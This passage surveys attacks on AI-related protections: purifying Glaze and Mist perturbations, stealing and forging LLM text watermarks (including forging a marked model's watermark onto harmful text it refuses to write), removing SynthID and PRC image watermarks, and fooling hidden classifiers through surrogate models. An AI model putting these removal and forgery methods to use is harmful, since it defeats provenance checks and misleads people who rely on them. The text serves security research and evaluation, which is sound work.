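p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²).

The first factor, p(x), is how probable x is as an ordinary picture, which the model has learned from large collections of untouched images. The second factor favours pictures close to y and depends only on the noise, which the attacker chose. Neither factor depends on how the protection works, so the attacker can run the same procedure on the output of a tool he has never heard of.

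This can remove the fixed pattern of coin tosses even if the attacker doesn't know the pattern. Suppose part of a picture is an even grey sky of brightness 100, the protection has moved each pixel up or down by 2 levels, and the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. An even sky is far more probable than a randomly speckled one, so the model outputs an even grey close to the average of the noisy pixels, which no longer contains the pattern. Over 100 pixels, that average is typically within about 1 level of 100.

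If the painter had given the sky a faint grain of her own, the model would have removed that too, or replaced it with a different grain. The noise hides fine detail along with δ, so the attacker wants to add only enough to hide δ.

Noisy Upscaling adds random noise to a protected picture, then runs it through the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures. Its developers trained it on pictures with random noise added, so it is good at removing that kind of noise, and much of δ disappears in the process. Pleimling and colleagues point out that without the added noise, the upscaler removes nothing from a protected picture. An earlier method, DiffPure, uses an ordinary diffusion model to remove the noise. The models behind both methods were available in 2022, before Glaze came out, so they can't have learned anything from Glaze's output.

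Later work confirms that DiffPure needs little adjustment. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that SimAC, a protection for photographs of people, and a close variant were both strong but failed completely once the pictures were purified. The attack worked with both weak and strong noise. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) adds that some people may weaken a protection by accident, because ordinary editing services often process or reconstruct a picture before changing it.

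### The 2024 test on artists' styles

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested such methods on Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which was originally meant for photographs of people. Glaze's developers could not share their code, so the team ran the released version 1.1.1 as a black box. They needed it only to make protected pictures for the test, and did not train any of their attacks on its output.

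The team protected works by ten artists and tried four ways of cleaning them: adding noise without rebuilding the picture, DiffPure, Noisy Upscaling, and IMPRESS++, which extends an earlier purifier called IMPRESS. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the protected one but changes little when an image generator encodes and reconstructs it. Protected pictures tend to change more, so this method uses some general knowledge of how such protections behave, but it doesn't need pairs of pictures from before and after protection.

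They then trained an image generator on the cleaned pictures and asked people to compare its imitations with ones made from art that had never been protected. The success rate was the share of votes for the imitation made from cleaned art, so 50% would mean that, as far as voters could tell, cleaning had completely undone the protection. Noisy Upscaling did best, with a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. At 40%, voters prefer the imitation made from unprotected art by only three to two.

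In one case, the mimic did not have to clean the pictures. Glaze worked when Hönig and colleagues trained a generator on protected pictures using the Glaze developers' own training program, but it had little effect when they switched to a common ready-made program. A mimic can therefore defeat a protection by accident if the protection's developers tested it on a narrower range of training methods than people use.

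The Glaze team issued version 2.1 in response. They write in a note on the attack that this version protects better than earlier ones, and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. They had first tested their own version of the noisy upscaler, and acknowledge that the original code produces better images. They had made a similar point about variation in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), which argues that IMPRESS does worse on lesser-known artists. Some variation is to be expected, because a model can rebuild an area of even colour more easily than the texture of a painter's brushwork. Martin and colleagues also describe Noisy Upscaling as more effective on flat art than on textured art.

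The success rates therefore apply to an old version of Glaze. But the new version was still vulnerable to attackers who had pairs of original and protected images. GLEAN and BridgePure both removed its changes after training on its output.

### Asking a general image model to denoise

Noisy Upscaling still takes some technical skill. In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead give the protected picture to a general image-to-image model with a prompt such as "Denoise the image". These models produce a new version of a picture by following a text instruction. They tested four openly available models (FLUX and the SD1.5, SDXL and SD3 versions of Stable Diffusion) and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

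The open models work much like the purifiers. They compress the picture into a shorter code, add noise to the code, and then remove the noise in steps guided by the prompt. A setting called strength determines how much noise they add, from none at 0 to enough to erase the picture completely at 1.

The team ran eight case studies without using any knowledge of how the protections worked. Two compared the method with Noisy Upscaling and LightShed. For each of the other six, the table shows the general model that the team judged best overall and the strongest alternative.

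| Protection | What the percentage means | No attack | General model | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Faces the attacker could reconstruct | 0% | 77.8% (SD3) | 63.3% (blurring) |
| PRC, a watermark for generated pictures | Watermarks still detected | 100% | 25.8% (FLUX) | 28.0% (DiffPure) |
| VINE, a watermark for existing pictures | Watermarks still detected | 100% | 87.8% (FLUX) | 6.6% (cropping) |
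| SIREN, a mark that shows who trained on a picture | Marks still traced | 100% | 1.6% (FLUX) | 10.1% (DiffPure) |
| Mist, on paintings by Van Gogh | Imitations with his style among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% (FLUX) | 48.2% (INSIGHT, an attack on style protections) |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark for generated pictures | Watermarks still detected | 100% | 68.1% (GPT-4o) | 17.6% (UnMarker, a watermark remover, with cropping) |

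UnGANable was a weak protection, since blurring the pictures was enough to defeat it for most faces. The Mist result is harder to interpret because the study used only 19 paintings and gives no figure for imitations of unprotected paintings. It shows that FLUX did better than INSIGHT, but not how completely either removed the protection.

The PRC watermark is the most informative case for secrecy. It hides a pseudorandom pattern in the picture, so an attacker without the key should not be able to learn the pattern however many marked pictures she collects. The detector, with a false alarm rate of at most one in 100,000, found the pattern in all 500 test pictures before FLUX processed them and in 129 afterwards. Pleimling and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the 100 of these with the highest detection confidence, and only one was still detectable. Together with the 29 that GPT-4o was not given,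 that left 30 of the original 500.

How much the picture has to change depends on the strength setting. The table shows this change as the typical difference per pixel, calculated from the team's reported picture-quality scores.

| Strength (FLUX) | Typical change per pixel | PRC watermarks still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 grey levels | 98.2% |
| 0.15 | 10 grey levels | 25.8% |
| 0.25 | 13 grey levels | 0.2% |

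These changes are much larger than the 2 levels of the invented pattern, but the picture can still look fine because the model has moved and redrawn small details instead of scattering errors over it. Most users of an unmarked picture wouldn't care about the changes, though a mimic who wants the exact texture of a painting might.

The attacks did use some information about the protections. The team chose the strength separately for most case studies and reported the best of eight prompts. With UnGANable, the worst prompt recovered 63.7% of faces and the best 77.8%. An attacker who wants to choose settings this way for a watermark has to know whether the detector still finds it. If the developer keeps the detector private, she can't check, and may have to use more strength than necessary and accept a worse picture. Careful adjustment isn't always needed, though. For the Van Gogh paintings,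 the team reused the settings from the PRC test.

An attack on the VINE watermark shows what an attacker can gain by looking at the outputs. VINE puts its watermark in the low frequencies of a picture, which image models tend to preserve, and most of the marks survived FLUX. But Pleimling and colleagues compared marked and unmarked pictures and noticed that the visible changes were concentrated at the edges. They cropped away 0.7% of each picture, about one or two pixels on each side, and enlarged the rest to the original size. The detector then found only 6.6% of the watermarks.

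### How the general models compare with attacks that use pairs

UnGANable provides the most direct comparison, because Pleimling and colleagues also trained a version of SDXL on 5,000 before-and-after pairs. That version recovered 69.7% of faces, while SDXL without the pairs recovered 63.7% with a prompt and 74.8% without one. SD3, which had seen no pairs either, did best. The model trained on pairs also changed the pictures about twice as much as prompted SDXL. So the pairs brought no clear benefit here, although a method designed for pairs, such as BridgePure, might have made better use of them.

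The comparison with LightShed used the cat pictures described earlier, which the team had protected with Mist. In a second test, six new people compared images made after GPT-4o had cleaned the pictures with images made after LightShed or Noisy Upscaling had cleaned them. Three people judged each of the 40 pairs. In the LightShed pairs, the GPT-4o image won every time for low noise and for looking like a cat, 94% of the time for realism and 87% of the time for detail.

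These figures probably overstate GPT-4o's advantage at removing protections. In the first test, people preferred its images even to those made from unprotected pictures, and found the unprotected version more realistic in only 18% of pairs. Removing a protection perfectly would only give back the original, so GPT-4o must also have improved the pictures. That helps someone who wants an attractive picture of a cat, but for a mimic copying a painter with a rough style, the improved paintings may be worse training material than the originals.

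The cat test may also have put LightShed at a disadvantage, because the team reduced its output from 512 by 512 pixels to 256 by 256. Mist had also done little harm for LightShed to undo, apart from making the images noisier.

The two user studies gave different results for Noisy Upscaling. In the test by Hönig and colleagues, it came fairly close to unprotected art. In the cat test, people found the images from unprotected pictures more realistic in 85% of pairs. Counting majorities instead of single votes explains only a small part of the difference. If each person prefers the unprotected version 60% of the time, a majority of three will do so about 65% of the time. The rest may be due to the small pictures, the different way of training the generator, or chance, as there were only about twenty pairs. The study by Hönig and colleagues is better evidence about artists' styles, but it used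 an older version of Mist.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, BridgePure, which learns from pairs of original and protected pictures, usually restored pictures more faithfully than purifiers that worked without such pairs, though not always against TAP. Which method works better depends on the protection and on whether the attacker needs a faithful copy or just a usable picture.

### Protections that anticipate the attack

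A developer who knows about these attacks can try to find a δ that survives them. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable by running SDXL on the picture after each step of the search for δ, so that the next step could adjust for the damage. They used 17 pictures whose earlier protection SDXL had removed, and SDXL removed the new protection from 14 of them. The search stopped making progress after about four steps.

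With SIREN, the team put FLUX into the training of the program that adds the mark. The share of generated images they could trace then fell from 99.1% to zero. FLUX may not have removed a working mark, because the training never converged and the team looked for the new marks with a detector trained on the old kind. They conclude that the countermeasure disrupted the marking process. Two straightforward attempts failed, but this doesn't show that such a protection is impossible.

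Other developers report more success. *StyleGuard* (2025) says that some earlier protections accounted for cropping and blurring in the search for δ, but this does not help against a diffusion model that rebuilds the picture. Including the whole purifier in the search would take too much computation. StyleGuard instead adds a little noise to the protected picture and searches for a δ that makes several substitute purifiers and upscalers estimate that noise badly. The aim is to make a purifier amplify the perturbation instead of removing it.

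*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) introduces AntiPure, a protection that also targets the purifier. In a test on faces, the generated images scored 0.55 for how closely they matched the protected person, compared with 0.61 for PhotoGuard and 0.59 for CAAT, two older protections. Lower scores mean better protection, so AntiPure helped, but only modestly.

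Such protections can make known purifiers less effective, but their developers can't change δ once the picture is online, and the attacker can use a purifier released later.

### What secrecy and outputs contribute

An attack that uses no information about a protection works equally well whether or not the protection is secret. Suppose a developer chose δ with a secret key, never let anyone else run the program, and deleted it afterwards. Nobody could make before-and-after pairs, but a mimic could still add noise to the posted picture and rebuild it. Whether any protection remained would depend on the size and shape of δ, and the developer can't make δ much larger without spoiling the picture. Secrecy could at most make it harder for the mimic to choose the best settings, but he could still look at his imitations and try again with different settings.

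Public access to protection tools can explain only part of the failure of image protections. If Glaze had been private from the start, nobody could have trained GLEAN or LightShed on its output, but the parts for Noisy Upscaling would still have been available.

Outputs remain valuable to an attacker who wants to know which pictures are protected. A general purifier returns a new picture whatever it receives, and it doesn't report whether there was anything to remove. A company that used one on all its scraped images would lose some detail in the unprotected ones as well. GLEAN, by contrast, left unprotected pictures almost unchanged, because it had learned what Glaze's changes look like. (It was not perfect at telling them from the art. *GLEAN* reports that it sometimes mistook wrinkles or paint texture for part of the protection and removed them. Even so, its twenty volunteers chose imitations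 made from its cleaned pictures about as often as those from the originals for Rembrandt, and somewhat less often for Doré and Van Gogh.)

Forging a watermark also requires information about the defence. Rebuilding a picture makes it more like ordinary pictures, which helps remove a watermark but not add one. FLUX could erase most PRC watermarks without the key, but an attacker who wanted to put a PRC watermark on her own picture would need the key or would have to learn enough about the watermark from pictures that carry it.

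## Learning a watermark from marked images and text

A watermark should be invisible to viewers or readers. Its detector should still find it after someone crops the picture or edits the text, and should almost never find it in anything the owner did not mark. Attackers should not be able to forge the mark, or to remove it without spoiling the picture or text.

Removing a watermark lets a student pass off a chatbot's essay as her own. But many AI models add no watermark, so a careful reader knows that unmarked text may come from a machine. Forging a watermark can do more harm, because people treat a mark as evidence. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, point out that if the mark includes customer numbers, a forger could incriminate a particular customer as well as the company. Pictures carry a similar risk. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID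 watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how Google's watermark exposed a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell. Someone who could forge that watermark could add it to a genuine photograph, and many people would then dismiss the photograph as fake.

### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, invited the public to break four audio watermarks in about three weeks. SDMI did not publish how the watermarks worked. For each one, contestants received three two-minute clips: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with the mark. They had to make a version of the third clip that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could send their attempts to an online checker, which told them whether they had succeeded.

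In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues report defeating all four marks. For the first, they split the paired clips into short stretches and calculated how the watermark had changed each frequency in them. They then reversed those changes in the other marked song. The checker accepted the result, although the team knew very little about the watermark then.

Further analysis showed that the watermark consisted of faint echoes. Their delays changed every fiftieth of a second and took six values between about 0.5 and 1.75 milliseconds. The sequence of delays seemed to repeat every sixteen changes, and the team suspected that this sequence was the secret key. Once they knew the scheme used echoes, they searched for patents and found one that appeared to describe it. Craver and colleagues say that Kerckhoffs's principle is surely "doubly true when the algorithm is patented".

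The second mark left gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz, which the researchers filled with random values. The third added short bursts near 1,350 hertz, which they filtered out or moved by shifting the pitch a quarter of a tone. They describe no analysis of the clips for the remaining mark. They stretched and squeezed the song's timing by up to 0.6 milliseconds, using a formula from their work on the echoes, and the detector no longer found the mark.

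A single pair was enough for the other three because each watermark changed both songs in much the same way. Whether the cleaned songs sounded good enough remained in dispute, though the attacks on the third mark also passed SDMI's listening test. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that SDMI's lawyer wrote to the team in April 2001 to warn that publication could expose them to legal action. Craver and colleagues published the paper at a security conference later that year.

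### A text watermark with a secret key

The text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with a public algorithm and a secret key. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. The watermark feeds the key and the previous token into a pseudorandom function, which selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green" tokens. The rest are "red". The model adds a fixed amount, δ, to every green token's score before it chooses. (This δ is unrelated to the one used for changes to a picture.) With δ = 2, a green token's odds relative to any red token rise about sevenfold.

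Someone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has L tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ)),

which is how far the count lies above the expected number, in units of its typical random variation. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step and the text has 300 tokens. An unmarked text should contain about 75 green tokens, give or take 7.5. If the detector counts 120, z is 6, which would happen by chance about once in a billion texts.

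Because the function is pseudorandom, knowing which tokens are green after "the" doesn't help anyone predict which are green after "a". But the model uses the same list every time it writes "the", and anyone can observe which tokens follow, so an attacker can work out the lists one by one without finding the key.

The developer can make this harder by having the list depend on the previous three tokens, so that each list comes up less often. But changing one word in a finished text then alters the lists for the next three positions, so rewording removes the mark more easily. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later recommended a compromise called SelfHash, which depends on three previous tokens and on the candidate token itself. Researchers had thought it safe from forgery. Unigram, by another team, is at the other extreme. It uses one green list for everything, so it resembles the fixed pattern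 of coin tosses.

### Estimating the favoured words

The attacker in the tests by Jovanović and colleagues knows the algorithm but not the key, and has no access to the detector. She proceeds as follows:

1. Send the marked model 30,000 prompts and keep its answers, which are up to 800 tokens long.
2. Give the same prompts to an ordinary model of her own, to learn what unmarked text looks like.
3. In each collection, count how often each token follows each context, meaning the tokens just before it.
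4. Divide the frequency in marked text by the frequency in unmarked text. If the ratio is well above 1, the token is probably green in that context.

A ratio below 1 gives a score of 0. Otherwise the score is half the ratio, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose "the" occurs 100,000 times in each collection, and "old" follows it 1,000 times in the unmarked text and 1,800 times in the marked text. The ratio is 1.8 and the score is 0.9. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 50 between such counts, so it is very unlikely to explain a difference of 800.

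This works when the context is a single token, but SelfHash uses a context of three. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are a trillion possible contexts, and the attacker has at most 24 million tokens of marked text, so most contexts never appear and many others appear only a few times. Even if a context occurs fifty times, "old" might follow it once or not at all, whether "old" is green or red.

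SelfHash has a feature that helps her. It computes a number for each of the three previous tokens and for the candidate, and only the smallest of these numbers and the candidate's own number affect the result. So at most one of the three previous tokens matters at a time, and the attacker can pool all the contexts in which the same token decides. She can't compute the numbers, but she can compare scores. If the scores for "the" and "very" together look more like those for "the" alone than those for "very" alone, "the" is probably the one that matters. Her final score is

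s* = (s₃ + 0.5·s₁ + 0.25·s₀) / 1.75,

where s₃ is the score for the full context, s₁ the score for the token that seems to decide, and s₀ the score without any context. When Jovanović and colleagues left out s₁ and s₀, forgery succeeded less than half the time instead of about 80%.

To forge the mark, the attacker adds a multiple of s* to each token's score while her own model writes a text. To remove it, she has a model paraphrase the marked text and subtracts a multiple of s* from each token's score. The table shows the results for four versions of the watermark, with ranges covering two marked models and two sets of prompts for each task. At the threshold used, the detector wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 ordinary texts. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated the text good enough, and a removal only if the paraphrase kept the meaning.

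| What the green list depends on | Forgery succeeded | Removal by paraphrasing alone | Removal with the estimated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the key (Unigram) | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| One previous token | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| Three previous tokens, added together | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |
| Three previous tokens and the candidate (SelfHash) | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |

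The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at OpenAI's January 2024 prices, and 10,000 queries worked nearly as well. Adding together three tokens made forgery harder but, as expected, made removal easier. The versions that resisted paraphrasing did so only while the attacker knew nothing about the lists. Once she had estimated them, she could both forge and remove the mark.

The attacker could also forge the watermark on text that the marked model would refuse to write. One marked model refused everything in a set of strongly harmful requests, and she had collected only its answers to harmless news prompts. With SelfHash, 87% of her own model's answers to harmful requests still passed as the marked model's work.

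A company could change the key, but its detector would have to keep checking for the old one, or it would miss the watermark in older texts. The lists the attacker had already estimated would stay useful as long as the detector accepted the old key. In a further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues, using several keys at once did not prevent forgery either.

They tested small, openly available models with up to 13 billion parameters, and their attacker knew how many previous tokens the watermark used. She would have had to work that out if the company had kept the algorithm secret. Later research suggests that secrecy would not have protected the mark for long. *DITTO* (2025) describes forgery by distillation, in which the attacker trains a model on the marked model's output so that it picks up whatever bias the watermark introduces. The same method worked on green lists and on SynthID's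 text watermark, which chooses words in a different way. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) presents an attack that learns from 10,000 marked texts, deliberately fewer than earlier attacks needed.

### Averaging marked pictures

With pictures, the attacker can average their pixel values, as she could with the fixed pattern of coin tosses, instead of counting words. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) evaluates this attack on twelve watermarking methods. The attack targets "content-agnostic" watermarks, which embed the same pattern whatever the picture shows. Once the attacker has extracted the pattern, she can subtract it from marked pictures with little visible damage.

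For some methods she can also add it to clean pictures. Tree-Ring is an example, even though it doesn't alter finished pictures directly. It hides a pattern of rings in the random noise that an image generator starts from. Because the rings are always the same, they leave a similar trace in each finished picture, and averaging recovers enough of that trace to make convincing forgeries.

*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* recommends watermarks that adapt to the picture, and suggests using several keys. If the developer picks at random from ten unrelated patterns, one for each key, the average of many marked pictures contains only a tenth of each pattern, and subtracting it removes only a tenth of the mark from any one picture. This doesn't work if the attacker can tell which pictures share a key, for example if each customer has a different key and the attacker is a customer. Using more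 keys also raises the chance of a false alarm, since the detector has to look for every pattern.

Simply averaging marked images won't reveal a watermark that adapts to each picture, but an attacker who has copies of the same pictures with and without the watermark may still be able to learn it. She won't have such pairs if the generator adds the watermark while making the picture.

### SynthID

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that the detector should still find the mark after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots the file. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images in May 2026, according to The Next Web, so a serious flaw would now affect more than one company.

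Google has published the method of the text version. The model draws several candidates for the next token and chooses between them in a tournament, where the key influences which candidate wins each round. *DITTO* forged this mark without finding the key. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, report a proof that one way of scoring texts for the mark is vulnerable when the number of rounds increases. They say an attack based on this breaks the text watermark completely and needs only black-box access.

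Google has been less open about the image version, in which one neural network adds the mark to a finished picture and another looks for it. Its paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) covers the system, but the detection code isn't public. However, anyone can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. An attacker can use such a service much as the SDMI contestants used the online checker, in what *Fraternal Twins* (2017) calls an oracle attack. Withdrawing the service would make the watermark less useful to the public.

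*MarkNull* (2026) reports a watermark removal test on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, using Gemini as the detector. The watermark survived one of the simpler attacks but suffered what the paper calls a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. The sample is small, and because the test covered only removal, it gives no evidence that anyone has learned the watermark well enough to forge it.

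In April 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered the image watermark. Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* explains that he had Gemini generate 200 completely black or white pictures, increased their contrast, and averaged them. Plain pictures are sensible for finding a fixed pattern. He identified some of the frequencies that carry the signal and tried to weaken them.

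He admitted that he had not erased the mark and had only interfered with the detector enough to make it fail. Google denied that his tool could systematically remove SynthID, and Punto Informatico concludes that he partly analysed the system without breaking it. Making the detector fail may be enough for someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, if the tool does so reliably. But partial knowledge of the frequencies is far from enough to forge the mark, and the claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID remains unproven.

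### Watermarks that look like chance

The attacks on green lists and fixed patterns work because marked items differ statistically from unmarked ones. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed eliminating this difference. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model's output from the unmarked model's, however many samples they request. An attacker can't learn a list of favoured words from such a watermark, because the list would let them distinguish the two models' outputs.

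Such a watermark is possible because generators make random choices. The developer can use pseudorandom bits to make those choices, and the key holder can recognise these bits. If a user edits the output, the detector recovers some of the bits wrongly and has to recognise the watermark from the rest. Christ and Gunn designed a tool for this in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). A pseudorandom error-correcting code, or PRC, produces strings of bits, called codewords, that look random to anyone without the secret key. Someone with the key can recognise a codeword even after many of its bits have changed.

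Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, explain the practical version. (They are not the team behind BridgePure.) The secret key is a long list of checks. Each check names a few positions in the codeword, for example the 5th, the 90th and the 2,000th, where the bits must add up to an even number. To make a codeword, the program randomly picks a string that passes all the checks, flips a few bits at random, and combines the result with a fixed random mask. The detector removes the mask and counts how many checks still hold. In a random string about half do. If each check names t positions and a fraction ω of the bits is wrong, the share that holds in a codeword is

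(1 + (1 − 2ω)ᵗ) / 2.

If each check covers three positions and 7.4% of the bits are wrong, a check has an 81% chance of holding. About 12,100 of 15,000 checks would hold, compared with 7,500, give or take 60, in a random string.

The flipped bits protect the secret because, without them, an attacker could collect codewords and find the checks by solving ordinary linear equations. The flips make some of the equations wrong, which turns the task into a problem called learning parity with noise. The usual method is to add equations together to eliminate unknowns, but the errors accumulate. If each equation is right 90% of the time, the sum of ten is right only about 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

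The proof that codewords look random relies on two unproven assumptions. The first is that this problem is hard. The second, called the planted XOR assumption, is that nobody can spot the checks hidden in the data used to make codewords. A stronger version of the first assumption, also unproven, is enough by itself. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes it as "sub-exponential hardness", meaning roughly that attackers would fail even with far more time than the usual definition of "feasible" allows.

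Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song used such a code for an image watermark in 2025. An image generator starts from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, half of them positive and half negative on average. The program keeps the size of each number and takes its sign from the codeword:

ỹᵢ = (1 − 2xᵢ)·|yᵢ|.

Here yᵢ is the original random number and xᵢ is the codeword's bit. A bit of 0 makes the number positive and a bit of 1 makes it negative. If the numbers are 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2 and the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the generator starts from −0.8, 1.3 and −0.2. To detect the mark, the key holder runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers, reads their signs and applies the checks.

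If the bits were truly random, the starting numbers would follow exactly the same bell curve as before, so the finished pictures would be ordinary. Someone who could recognise pictures made from codewords could take any string of bits, use it for the signs, generate a picture, and see whether she recognised it. She could then distinguish codewords from random bits, which the proof rules out. The argument applies to every method of analysing the pictures, including methods nobody has invented yet. Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network to find the mark without the key, and it failed.

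### Attacks on the code

The theorem guarantees security for sufficiently long codewords, but a picture has room only for fairly short ones. Wang and colleagues found three attacks on codes of realistic size. All three start from the data used to make codewords, which the team treats as a public key. Anyone can then add the mark, but only the holder of the secret key can detect it. This would suit a regulator who wants many companies to use one watermark, but it also lets anyone mark anything they generate.

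The most direct attack recovers some of the secret checks. It computes many small combinations from each half of the public key and looks for pairs that cancel. Against the image watermark, this takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ steps at any recommended setting, which ordinary computers can do. In tests with three positions per check, the recovered checks identified 93% of marked pictures with no false alarms.

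Another attack uses a flaw in how the programs generate keys. With three positions per check, nearly every key forces some pairs of bits in the codeword to be equal, except where the random flips have changed one of them. An attacker who knows which bits these are can look for the matches, and this identified 96% of the marked pictures. Wang and colleagues offer a corrected key generation method that makes such pairs very unlikely.

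The remaining attack removes the mark by identifying which bits the program flipped and then changing others, so that the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. On 100 pictures, it removed 67% of the marks when no pixel could change by more than 8 of the 255 grey levels, and 96% when the limit was 16. Longer codewords would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need more than 16 million bits to meet modern security standards, while the largest set of starting numbers they consider for Stable Diffusion has 65,536.

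None of the three attacks works from marked pictures alone. A company that keeps both keys secret is still protected by the underlying assumptions, though short codewords leave a smaller safety margin than cryptographers normally want.

The text version has a more basic problem. After "the United States of", a good model's next word is almost fixed, so it can't carry the codeword's bits. When Wang and colleagues added the mark to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, even someone with the secret key couldn't detect it at normal settings. They made the model's output more random until the key holder could detect the mark in 60% of texts, but by then the model was mixing languages and the text was hard to read.

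Undetectability also does not prevent every forgery. A mark that survives editing will survive an edit that changes the meaning, such as inserting "not" into a marked sentence or adding an object to a marked picture. An attacker with a similar image generator could probably also estimate the starting numbers of one marked picture and use them to generate a different one, copying the codeword without understanding it. The company might notice the same codeword recurring, but the checks alone would not reveal the copy.

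### Removing a mark that nobody can learn

To remove a PRC watermark, an attacker only has to make the detector read enough signs wrongly, and she doesn't need to know which ones matter. The formula for the checks shows how the mark fades as errors increase:

| Signs read wrongly | Checks that hold, 3 positions each | Checks that hold, 7 positions each |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 61% | 51% |
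| 30% | 53% | 50.1% |
| 40% | 50.4% | 50.0% |

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the detector read 7.4% of the signs wrongly even when nobody had attacked the picture, because it can't run the generator backwards perfectly. With 15,000 checks, the share that holds in an unmarked picture typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points around 50%. Simply counting the checks that hold would therefore miss a code with seven positions per check once 30% of the signs were wrong, and a code with three once 40% were wrong. More positions per check make the mark easier to destroy, but they also make the checks harder for an attacker to find. The designers recommend seven for cryptographic security, although they used three in most of their experiments.

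The proof's assumptions don't cover how many signs change when someone redraws the picture, so a longer key would not have stopped the image model FLUX from erasing most PRC watermarks. An attacker can damage the codewords already in a picture even when the watermark's secrecy keeps her from learning how to produce new ones.

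## Hidden classifiers, and how defences against adversarial examples are tested

A filter that blocks abusive pictures or malicious emails reveals much less than a watermarking program, because the model runs on the operator's servers and outsiders see at most a score, often only a verdict. Attackers can still learn enough from these answers to get past some filters. Researchers who test classifiers therefore usually assume that the attacker already knows how the defence works. They took this rule from cryptography, although their defences have little in common with ciphers.

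### Why small changes can fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer. With pictures, researchers usually add that the change must be small, so that the right answer stays the same. In symbols, x' is an adversarial example made from x if

D(x, x') ≤ ε

and the classifier gets x' wrong, where D measures how different the two pictures are. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that this definition doesn't suit every task. Someone who disguises a malicious program, for instance, can change as much of it as they like, provided it still does its job. (Glaze makes the same kind of change to a picture for the artist's benefit, and the model it fools belongs to the mimic.)

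An invented filter shows why small changes may be enough. It gives each of a picture's 10,000 pixels a weight of +1 or −1, multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, and blocks the picture if the total is too high. Raising or lowering each pixel at random by one grey level typically changes the total by about √10,000 = 100. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the pixels with positive weights by one level and raise the others by one, which reduces the total by 10,000.

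A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight per pixel. But anyone who has the network can calculate its gradient, which gives similar information for one particular picture, namely how quickly the network's error would grow if each pixel became brighter. A simple attack called the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ c(x, y)).

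Here y is the right answer, c is the error and ∇ₓ c is the gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

An outsider can't calculate the gradient of a hidden model, but a rough copy of the model may be enough for an attack. If the attacker's copy of the invented filter has the right sign for only 60% of the weights, following those signs still reduces the total by 10,000 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2,000, twenty times the typical effect of random changes.

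### Training a surrogate on the hidden model's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogate models of classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Each company offered a service that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries about new inputs. The team uploaded a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the models they attacked were their own, but none of the services let them see inside the finished model. They recorded only which digit it named for each picture, and proceeded as follows:

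1. Collect a few suitable pictures, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the hidden model and record its answers.
3. Train a surrogate on the pictures and answers.
4. Alter each picture slightly in the direction to which the surrogate's answer is most sensitive, and add the altered pictures to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Use the surrogate's gradient to make adversarial examples, and submit those to the hidden model.

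Step 4 doubles the number of pictures each time, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds. The team had also tried submitting random noise, but the surrogates did not learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like the digits the model had to recognise.

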